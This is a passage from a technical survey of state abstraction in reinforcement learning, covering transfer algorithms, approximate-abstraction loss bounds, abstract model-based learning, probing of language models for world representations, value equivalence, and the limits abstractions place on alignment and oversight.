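All this assumes that the agent already knows which states to group. To find the groups under $\phi_{Q^*}$, $\phi_{a^*}$ or $\phi_{\pi^*}$, it generally has to know the optimal Q-values or actions, which means solving the MDP that the abstraction was supposed to simplify. An agent that knows the rewards and transitions can find the model-irrelevance groups without solving the MDP first, but this abstraction usually merges fewer states.

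Walsh and colleagues proposed to spread the cost over many related tasks. Their General Abstraction Transfer Algorithm (GATA) starts from a sample of source tasks and has five steps:

1. Solve each source task.
2. Group its states with one of the five abstractions.
3. Find which state variables the groups depend on.
4. Keep every variable that matters in at least one source task.
5. Drop the others in the target task, then plan or learn there.

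With $\phi_{\text{model}}$ and a known model, the first step is unnecessary. (The paper's formal definition of a "relevant" variable is the wrong way round: the condition it gives, that ignoring the variable merges only states that $\phi$ also merges, describes an irrelevant one.)

If the sample of source tasks is large enough, the guarantees for planning and Q-learning also hold in the target task. In one grid world, a colour and a counter each take 100 values, so every cell has 10,000 combinations. GATA reduces these to 100 with $\phi_{Q^*}$ and to one with $\phi_{a^*}$. With $\phi_{\pi^*}$ it keeps only the X coordinate, and standard planning gives a suboptimal policy. Walsh and colleagues score each method by the time needed to find an optimal policy without transfer divided by the time needed with it. $\phi_{\pi^*}$ scores 0 because planning never finds an optimal policy, while $\phi_{Q^*}$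 and $\phi_{a^*}$ score at least 1. They conclude that $\phi_{a^*}$ gives the smallest abstract models for which optimal planning is guaranteed.

The score leaves out the time spent on the source tasks, which GATA makes up for only if enough target tasks follow. Walsh and colleagues also left open how many source tasks are enough. Abel later gave a figure for a related method, which merges two states if they pass the chosen test in a large enough share of the sampled tasks. Sampling $\ln(2/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ tasks is enough to estimate that share to within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this is about 1,200 tasks, and the agent must first solve all of them if the test uses optimal Q-values. The guarantee applies to one pair of states at a time, so in a large MDP some pairs may still be grouped incorrectly.

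### When states are only nearly equal

Exact tests may find nothing to merge. In an MDP with 100 states and random transitions, *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* reports that no two states had identical optimal Q-values. The paper, which Abel wrote with D. Ellis Hershkowitz and Michael Littman, therefore allows two states to merge if their optimal Q-values differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every action. With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy of the resulting abstract MDP satisfies:

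$$V^*(s)-V^{\pi_\phi}(s)\le\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit on the agent's loss in value is 2. The proof first bounds the error in the abstract MDP's Q-values at $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma) = 0.1$. The planner may therefore overrate one action by 0.1 and underrate another by 0.1, so a single wrong choice loses at most 0.2. The agent may make such a choice at every step, and the discounted sum of the losses is at most $0.2/(1-\gamma) = 2$. The highest possible value with these rewards is $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$, so a tolerance of a thousandth of that range could lead to a loss of a fifth of it. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$ the limit reaches 10, which is the whole range, so it guarantees nothing.

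The version in Abel's thesis, $2\varepsilon\,\text{RMax}/(1-\gamma)^2$, mistakenly includes the maximum reward as an extra factor. The original formula already accounts for the scale of the rewards, because doubling all rewards also doubles the Q-values, the tolerance $\varepsilon$ needed for the same groups, and the loss. The thesis's own proof ends with $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. The extra factor makes no difference when the maximum reward is 1 and only loosens the limit when it is above 1, but when it is below 1, the factor gives a stronger guarantee than the proof supports.

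In practice the loss can be much smaller than the limit. In a version of the taxi task with 626 states and a discount factor of 0.95, a tolerance of 0.02 reduced the number of states without any loss of value, although the formula allows a loss of up to 16 out of a possible 20. Value began to fall just above a tolerance of 0.025. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* attributes the sudden drop to the task, in which the agent earns nothing once the abstraction loses information needed to reach the goal. In the random MDP, which has many near-optimal policies, value declined gradually. These experiments show how much compression is possible but not how much computation it saves, because the researchers solved each MDP before grouping its states.

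A similar guarantee exists for states with nearly equal rewards and transitions. The original limit had $(1-\gamma)^3$ in the denominator, but Abel reports that Taïga and colleagues found a mistake in the proof and improved the result by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Starre (2025), in *Lost in abstraction*, a doctoral thesis from Delft, proves a version with separate tolerances $\eta_R$ for rewards and $\eta_T$ for transition probabilities, where $|\bar{S}|$ is the number of abstract states:

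$$V^*(s)-V^{\pi_\phi}(s)\le\frac{2\eta_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{2\gamma\,\eta_T\,|\bar{S}|\,\text{RMax}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With equal tolerances and a maximum reward of 1, this equals the improved limit. For four abstract states, tolerances of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is 7.4 out of 10. The limit grows with the number of abstract states because small errors in the probability of reaching each one can add up.

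Another problem with near-equality is that, unlike exact equality, it is not transitive. Suppose three states have Q-values of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 for some action and are otherwise alike. With a tolerance of 0.01, the first can merge with the second and the second with the third, but the first and third are too far apart. As a result, the groups depend on the order in which an algorithm considers the states, and finding the smallest set of groups is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general.

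Abel avoids this by dividing the range of Q-values into intervals of width $d$ and merging two states only if their values fall in the same interval for every action. This relation is transitive, and an algorithm can find the coarsest grouping by comparing each pair of states once. The limit on the loss is the same as before, with $d$ in place of $\varepsilon$. But two almost identical values can fall on opposite sides of a boundary. Each action can split a group in two this way, so the method may need up to $2^{|A|}$ times as many groups as the best solution, or 16 times with four actions.

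### Learning a model from abstract observations

Many learning algorithms estimate the rewards and transitions and then plan with the estimates. R-MAX, a standard example, assigns the maximum reward to every action the agent hasn't tried often enough, which leads the agent to explore, and it is guaranteed to learn efficiently. Abel showed that this guarantee can fail if the agent observes only abstract states, even when the abstraction can express a near-optimal policy.

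The counterexample is a chain of three states with the actions left, right and loop. Looping gives a large reward in the last state and almost none in the other two. The first two states have optimal Q-values within about 0.05 of each other, so an approximate $Q^*$ abstraction merges them. Starting in the first state, R-MAX tries left, right and loop in turn. Left keeps it where it is, right takes it to the second state, loop keeps it there, and the next left takes it back. It never takes right twice in a row, so it never reaches the last state. Eventually its learned model has no transition out of the merged state, and it loops there forever for a tiny reward.

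Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022) identified a more general difficulty in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Proofs for algorithms like R-MAX usually rely on independent samples, meaning that the outcome of taking an action in a state doesn't help predict the outcome the next time the agent takes it there. This can fail with abstract states. In the hallway with rows 2 and 3 merged, the result of one move up can reveal the result of the next. Starre and colleagues proved that samples can be dependent using a four-state MDP with only one action, so the dependence doesn't come from the agent's choices.

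The solution is to compare each outcome with the expected outcome in the ground state where the agent actually was. Given everything that has happened so far, the difference between the two is zero on average. These differences form a martingale difference sequence, and there are known limits on how far the average of such a sequence can stray from zero, even though the samples are dependent. The transition frequencies that the agent records must therefore approach an average over the ground states, weighted by each state's share of the agent's visits. The agent never sees these weights, and they change as it learns, but they are always valid weights for an abstract MDP. If all the states in a group have nearly the same rewards and transitions, any choice of weights gives nearly the same abstract MDP.

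Starre and colleagues used this to extend the R-MAX guarantee to abstract observations. The number of steps needed to get near-optimal performance depends on the number of abstract states rather than ground states, and the error includes a term for the inaccuracy of the abstraction. This is consistent with Abel's counterexample, which violates two of the guarantee's assumptions. The guarantee requires states grouped together to have similar transitions, but going right from the first state of the chain stays in the group, while going right from the second always leaves it. It also assumes that the agent eventually revisits every state under any policy, which is not true of the chain.

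Bounds on value loss compare the abstract policy with an optimal one, which an agent with little time or data wouldn't find anyway. In experiments on tasks where the agent cannot observe the full state, Starre found that an abstract model could improve performance even when it left out information needed for optimal behaviour. Smaller models allowed faster planning, and they also helped when every model got the same number of simulations, because merging states pools their data. With enough data, the full model may overtake the abstract one.

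### Refining the abstraction during learning

If coarse models are better early on and fine ones later, the agent needs some way to decide when to switch. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, derives a rule from the following limit, where $\hat{V}$ stands for the values learned in the abstract MDP and carried back to the ground states:

$$\max_s|\hat{V}(s)-V^*(s)|\le\frac{\text{learning error}+\text{abstraction error}}{1-\gamma}$$

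The learning error is roughly how much another round of value iteration would change the abstract values. The abstraction error measures how far the ground states are from the states that represent them, with each action paired with its closest match, as in the lax metric of Taylor and colleagues. With a discount factor of 0.9 and both errors at 0.05, the limit is 1, and further learning cannot bring it below 0.5. Rosas therefore recommends starting with a coarse abstraction and refining it once the learning error has fallen to about the size of the abstraction error.

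Rosas uses rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression, to move smoothly from coarse to fine abstractions. The method assigns each state to abstract states with certain probabilities, rather than to exactly one group, and does the same for actions. One parameter sets how much accuracy matters relative to compression, and another sets how strongly to compress actions relative to states. Without randomness or loss, the method reproduces bisimulation and MDP homomorphisms.

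In tests on small control problems, the method came close to optimal performance while discarding much of the information about states and actions. But it needs an estimate of the distances between state-action pairs before it can start. The worst-case distance in the formula also takes a lot of computation, so the method minimises an average instead, which can be small even if a few rarely visited states are badly represented.

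## Use in research on world models and alignment

An agent that does a task well may have learned how its world works, or only as much as the task needs. The difference matters when the goal changes, because an agent that can predict the effects of its actions can plan for the new goal, while one that has memorised good actions may have to start again. Researchers usually ask whether an AI system contains a world model, an internal representation from which it can predict what its actions will lead to. Li, Walsh and Littman's scheme allows answers between yes and no. A representation at the level of $\phi_{\text{model}}$ supports predictions, one at $\phi_{Q^*}$ gives only the value of each action, and one at $\phi_{\pi^*}$ gives only the next action.

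### Probing language models for three levels

Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, used these three levels to study large language models (LLMs). Some earlier studies had read the state of a described world from a model's internal activations, and others had tried and failed. Li, Cao and Cheung suspected that the failures came from looking for the complete state in models that needed only part of it.

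They designed a planning task called REPLACE, in which an LLM reads where some objects are and where they should end up, then writes the moves that get them there. In one example, five containers stand in a row. The agent is at the second, which holds a creature and a letter. It has to pick up the letter, fetch a key from the first container, and move a beer from the third to the fourth. The crown in the fifth container stays where it is.

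Under $\phi_{\pi^*}$, the agent needs to know only that the letter is the next object and is within reach. $\phi_{Q^*}$ adds where the agent is, what it is holding, what is within reach and which containers it still has to visit. $\phi_{\text{model}}$ (which the paper renames "world-irrelevant") keeps the current and desired location of every object, including the crown, and drops only the containers' names.

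There are two datasets. GRIPPER has containers in a row and tasks that take two to six actions, and COOK has rooms in a two-by-three grid. The models included versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Phi-3 and Pythia. Some saw two solved examples in the prompt, and others received fine-tuning, meaning further training, on 10,000 solved tasks. For each fact about the world, the researchers trained a probe, a small neural network that tries to predict the fact from the activations with which the LLM chooses its next word. They rescaled the probes' scores so that 0 means no better than random guessing and 100 means perfect. These are the averages at each level:

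| Model and dataset | Tasks solved (%) | Full state | $\phi_{\text{model}}$ | $\phi_{Q^*}$ | $\phi_{\pi^*}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b, prompted, GRIPPER | 10 | 16 | 15 | 27 | 27 |
| Phi3-17b, prompted, GRIPPER | 19 | 28 | 26 | 38 | 48 |
| Llama3-8b, fine-tuned, GRIPPER | 89 | 29 | 31 | 73 | 88 |
| Llama3-8b, fine-tuned, COOK | 87 | 29 | 33 | 76 | 83 |

Fine-tuning greatly improved the recovery of goal-oriented facts but improved the recovery of other facts much less. The averages for the two general levels are inflated because they include the agent's own location, which $\phi_{Q^*}$ also needs and which the probes recovered almost perfectly from the fine-tuned Llama3-8b. The score for the objects' current locations was only 8.

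Two further experiments support the same conclusion. Object colours are irrelevant in GRIPPER, and a probe for whether a nearby object lacked a given colour scored 0. In a version where the agent has to repaint objects, the probe scored 38. The researchers also fine-tuned a model on action sequences that contained random detours, to see whether more exploration would teach it more about the world. The score for $\phi_{\text{model}}$ fell slightly, from 31 to 27.

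The models had not necessarily lost track of the objects. When the probes read the activations at the words that name the objects, instead of those at the point of decision, they recovered the locations with a score of 96 in a fine-tuned Llama 2 model. The network still held the information but had not carried it into the activations from which it chose its next action. Li, Cao and Cheung also acknowledge that a successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses what the probe finds. Their models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, though the method of separating the levels remains more relevant.

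### The Othello board and later tests

The method casts doubt on a well-known piece of evidence that neural networks learn world models. Researchers trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on the move sequences of Othello games and found that its activations encoded the board, which many took as proof of a world model. Li, Cao and Cheung point out that the full set of legal moves reveals most of the board, so a network that learned only what it needs to predict legal moves would still have to encode nearly all of it. The coarsest useful abstraction in Othello is therefore almost the same as the full state, and finding the board in the activations does not show whether the network has a general world model or a task-specific one.

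*From Tokens to States* (2026) calls Othello-GPT the cleanest demonstration of a world model inside a language model, citing a linear encoding of the board with over 99% accuracy. That figure shows that the model encodes the board, but not why. Behavioural tests have a similar limitation. *Tracking World States with Language Models* compares the legal moves in a model's predicted chess position with those in the real one. This doesn't require access to activations, but it still measures the state through the moves it allows. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 80–86% accuracy on small mazes, but knowing the right next step would be enough to achieve this.

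Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, tested whether models use the representations they build. They arranged fruit names on a grid and gave an LLM a list of the fruits visited on a random walk across it. The model then had to name the fruit two steps to the right of a given one, with "right" defined by a few examples. Earlier in 2026, Lepori and colleagues had found that models build a representation of such a grid but fail at the task.

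Matsutani and colleagues added complete demonstrations from other grids with different fruit placements, and accuracy improved in nine models from seven families. Probes recovered the grid equally well with and without demonstrations. But erasing the grid from the model's activations, compared with erasing unrelated information, damaged its answers more when it had demonstrations. So the demonstrations helped the model use its representation of the grid rather than build a better one.

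The grid specifies which steps are possible, so it is closer to a model of dynamics than anything the probes found at the point of decision in REPLACE. But predicting the next fruit in a random walk also requires knowing which fruits are neighbours, so the representation may be exactly what the prediction task needs, as in Othello.

### Models that get only the values right

Some reinforcement learning agents learn an explicit model, but even these may leave out the dynamics. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) call two models value equivalent if one step of the Bellman calculation gives the same result under both, for chosen sets of policies and of functions that assign values to states. Fewer models qualify as these sets grow, and only the true model qualifies when they include every policy and function.

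In *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), Grimm and colleagues relaxed the condition so that a model only has to give the right long-run value for every policy in the set. Many wrong models then qualify, even if the set contains all policies. In the eight-state example, a model could treat state 2 as a copy of state 1 and still give the right value under every policy, although it would be wrong about both the reward and the next state. Grimm and colleagues proved that planning with any such model produces an optimal policy. The abstract MDP that predicted a reward of 0.5, which no state gave, was wrong in a similar way.

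He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, explicitly link value equivalence to state abstraction by describing properly value-equivalent models as $Q^\pi$-irrelevance abstractions for the chosen policies. MuZero, a DeepMind system, reached superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi with a learned model that predicts rewards, values and moves but not the next observation. Grimm and colleagues had shown that a simplified version of MuZero's training objective limits the error in proper value equivalence.

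He and colleagues then measured how close MuZero comes in practice, using 80 agents trained on two control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. The learned models were generally too inaccurate to evaluate policies, and became less accurate as a policy moved away from the behaviour that had produced the training data. MuZero still plans well partly because its search favours actions to which its policy network assigns high probability, where the model is more accurate. Such a model is poorly suited to predicting what would happen if the agent behaved very differently, which safety researchers often want to know.

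### Why competence at many goals is different

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a result that seems to point the other way. They consider an agent that accepts goals such as "reach this state, then that one". The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of steps in such a sequence, and the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible for every goal up to that depth. The environment must be finite and fully observed, its rules must not change, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent's choices then determine an estimate $\hat{P}$ of every transition probability, with an error of at most:

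$$|\hat{P}(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a)|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(s'\mid s,a)\,(1-P(s'\mid s,a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof extracts the probability by offering the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$ with probability 0.3. With its first move, the agent commits to one of two goals: that at most $k$ of its next 100 attempts at $a$ in $s$ will lead to $s'$, or that more than $k$ will. A good agent chooses the second goal when $k$ is small and the first when $k$ is large, switching near $k=30$. The probability can therefore be estimated from the switching point without access to the agent's internals. Each attempt counts as two steps and the first move as one, so these goals have depth 201. For a perfect agent at that depth, the formula limits the error to about 0.05.

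Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose at random or see only part of the state, and showed that a smaller range of goals is enough. Real agents are much better at some things than others, so *World Models in Pieces* (2026) gives guarantees for individual transitions, each based on goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition.

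This is consistent with a single-task policy that discards the dynamics. If "up" worked only 60% of the time in the hallway and otherwise left the agent in place, going up would still be optimal in every cell. The policy is the same in both hallways, so the probability cannot be inferred from it. Richens and colleagues also prove, similarly, that the choices of an agent that is optimal only for goals about the next step place no useful limit on the transition probabilities.

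State abstraction is easy to connect to their theorem, although it is not part of the theorem. Each goal amounts to a different reward. An abstraction for several goals can merge two states only if they can be merged for every one of those goals, which is why GATA keeps any variable that matters in at least one source task. With enough varied goals, almost no states can be merged.

The REPLACE results look harder to reconcile with the theorem, because the fine-tuned models solved tasks with thousands of different target situations. But the theorem concerns how a policy responds across all possible goals, while the probes examined activations from a model pursuing one goal. A system can draw on knowledge of the dynamics when the goal changes and still use little of it in any single decision.

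### What an abstraction may leave out

The definitions matter for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, because they show a limit of behavioural evidence. An agent using $\phi_{\pi^*}$ can perform perfectly on one task yet may be unable to predict the results of its actions or pursue a different goal. Testing for these abilities would require varying the goals or asking for predictions that the original task didn't need.

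Finding $\phi_{\text{model}}$ in a system would not show that the system represents every effect of its actions, because this level of abstraction also depends on the reward. Suppose a lamp stands in the left-hand cell of row 2 in the hallway and breaks if the agent walks into it. The lamp affects neither the reward nor any later move. The hallway now has 24 ground states, one for each combination of cell and lamp condition, but $\phi_{\text{model}}$ still permits the same four groups. An agent that plans with those groups predicts its rewards and its row perfectly. If it starts in the left-hand cell of row 1, it also breaks the lamp, but its abstract states do not record the damage.

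In the extreme case where every action gives the same reward everywhere, all states satisfy the condition for $\phi_{\text{model}}$ and can merge into one, however complicated the world is. This level preserves only the part of the world's dynamics that bears on the reward. Grimm and colleagues give the background of an image as an example of a feature whose dynamics a model may get arbitrarily wrong without harming its plans. The lamp fits the same description, although its owner would not consider it background.

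Adding a penalty for breaking the lamp would prevent some of the merges, but someone has to notice the omission first. Richens and colleagues suggest that supervisors could extract a world model from a capable agent and use it to check the agent's plans. This may well help, but their method recovers transitions between states that the questioner has named in the goals, so the extracted model won't include the lamp if the questioner's description leaves it out.

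One partial remedy is to choose what the abstraction must preserve without basing that choice on a single task. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, build abstract states from predictions of "outcomes", features of the environment relevant to reward but not specific to one task. They compare abstractions using Li, Walsh and Littman's definition of finer and coarser abstractions. In their experiments, skills learned on these states considerably sped up learning in new tasks. The choice of outcomes still determines what the agent can ignore.

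### Natural abstractions

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed that some abstractions don't depend on anyone's choice of goal. According to his 2021 natural abstraction hypothesis, most of the detail in a physical system has no effect far away, and a much smaller summary captures what does. For instance, the exact positions of the molecules in a gas soon stop affecting anything outside the container, but its temperature and pressure continue to matter. Wentworth conjectures that people's everyday concepts are summaries of this kind and that many different kinds of mind would learn roughly the same ones.

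The comparison between Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis and Li, Walsh and Littman's 2006 scheme is informal, and the hypothesis did not grow out of the scheme. Both involve discarding detail, but they define relevance differently. In the 2006 scheme, a difference between two states matters if it affects rewards, values or choices, while for Wentworth it matters if it carries information about distant parts of the world. Under his definition, a broken lamp could be relevant even to an agent with no stake in it, because it leaves a room dark and its owner annoyed. If the hypothesis is right, a capable AI system would probably have a concept of the broken lamp that its designers could locate and refer to when specifying what the system should avoid.

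The REPLACE experiments are at most weak evidence against this hypothesis. Colour was missing from the activations until the task required it, but those activations were used for a single decision, and the hypothesis is about which concepts a system has available. Even if the hypothesis is true, a system that has the concept might not give it any weight.

### Agents whose state is their history

The scheme assumes that the agent observes a Markov state, but systems that work from text or camera images rarely do. Marcus Hutter removed this assumption in *Extreme State Aggregation beyond MDPs* (2014). The full history of an agent's observations, rewards and actions always satisfies the Markov property because it leaves nothing out, but no history occurs twice, so an agent cannot learn about each one separately. Hutter showed that the agent can group histories with nearly equal optimal Q-values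 and solve an ordinary MDP over the groups. The resulting policy is near-optimal in the original problem even if the sequence of groups is not Markov. This works because, as with merged states, the errors in rewards and transitions cancel in the values.

This also limits how many abstract states an agent could need. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, Q-values lie between 0 and 10. By the earlier limit for approximate $\phi_{Q^*}$, intervals of width 0.005 keep the loss to at most 1. This gives 2,000 intervals per action, so four million abstract states are enough for any environment with two actions. With ten actions, the number exceeds $10^{33}$. Sultan Majeed and Hutter later greatly reduced this growth by breaking each action into a series of two-way choices. They also proved in 2018 that Q-learning can converge when merged histories share their optimal Q-values,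 even without the Markov property. These results show that a small enough abstraction exists, but they don't provide a way to find it.

LLM agents face a practical version of this problem, since they commonly keep every past observation and action in their prompt. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, cite the 2006 scheme as their starting point and replace the history with a short state that a program updates at each step:

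$$s_t=\phi(s_{t-1},o_t,a_{t-1})$$

Here $o_t$ is the new observation and $a_{t-1}$ the previous action. An LLM proposes and revises candidate programs, and the search favours those that keep the agent's success rate up while shortening its input. The agent stays fixed. Preserving the success rate is a looser condition than the one for $\phi_{\pi^*}$, because the agent may act differently as long as it succeeds about as often. The programs cut the average input by up to 71% in ALFWorld and 57% in ScienceWorld, two text-based environments. The success rate was 1.7 percentage points higher than with the full history, a difference within the margin of error.

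The programs can discard anything that the success rate doesn't depend on, so they would probably discard a record of a broken lamp. But they are ordinary code, so a person can read them to find out what the agent will remember.
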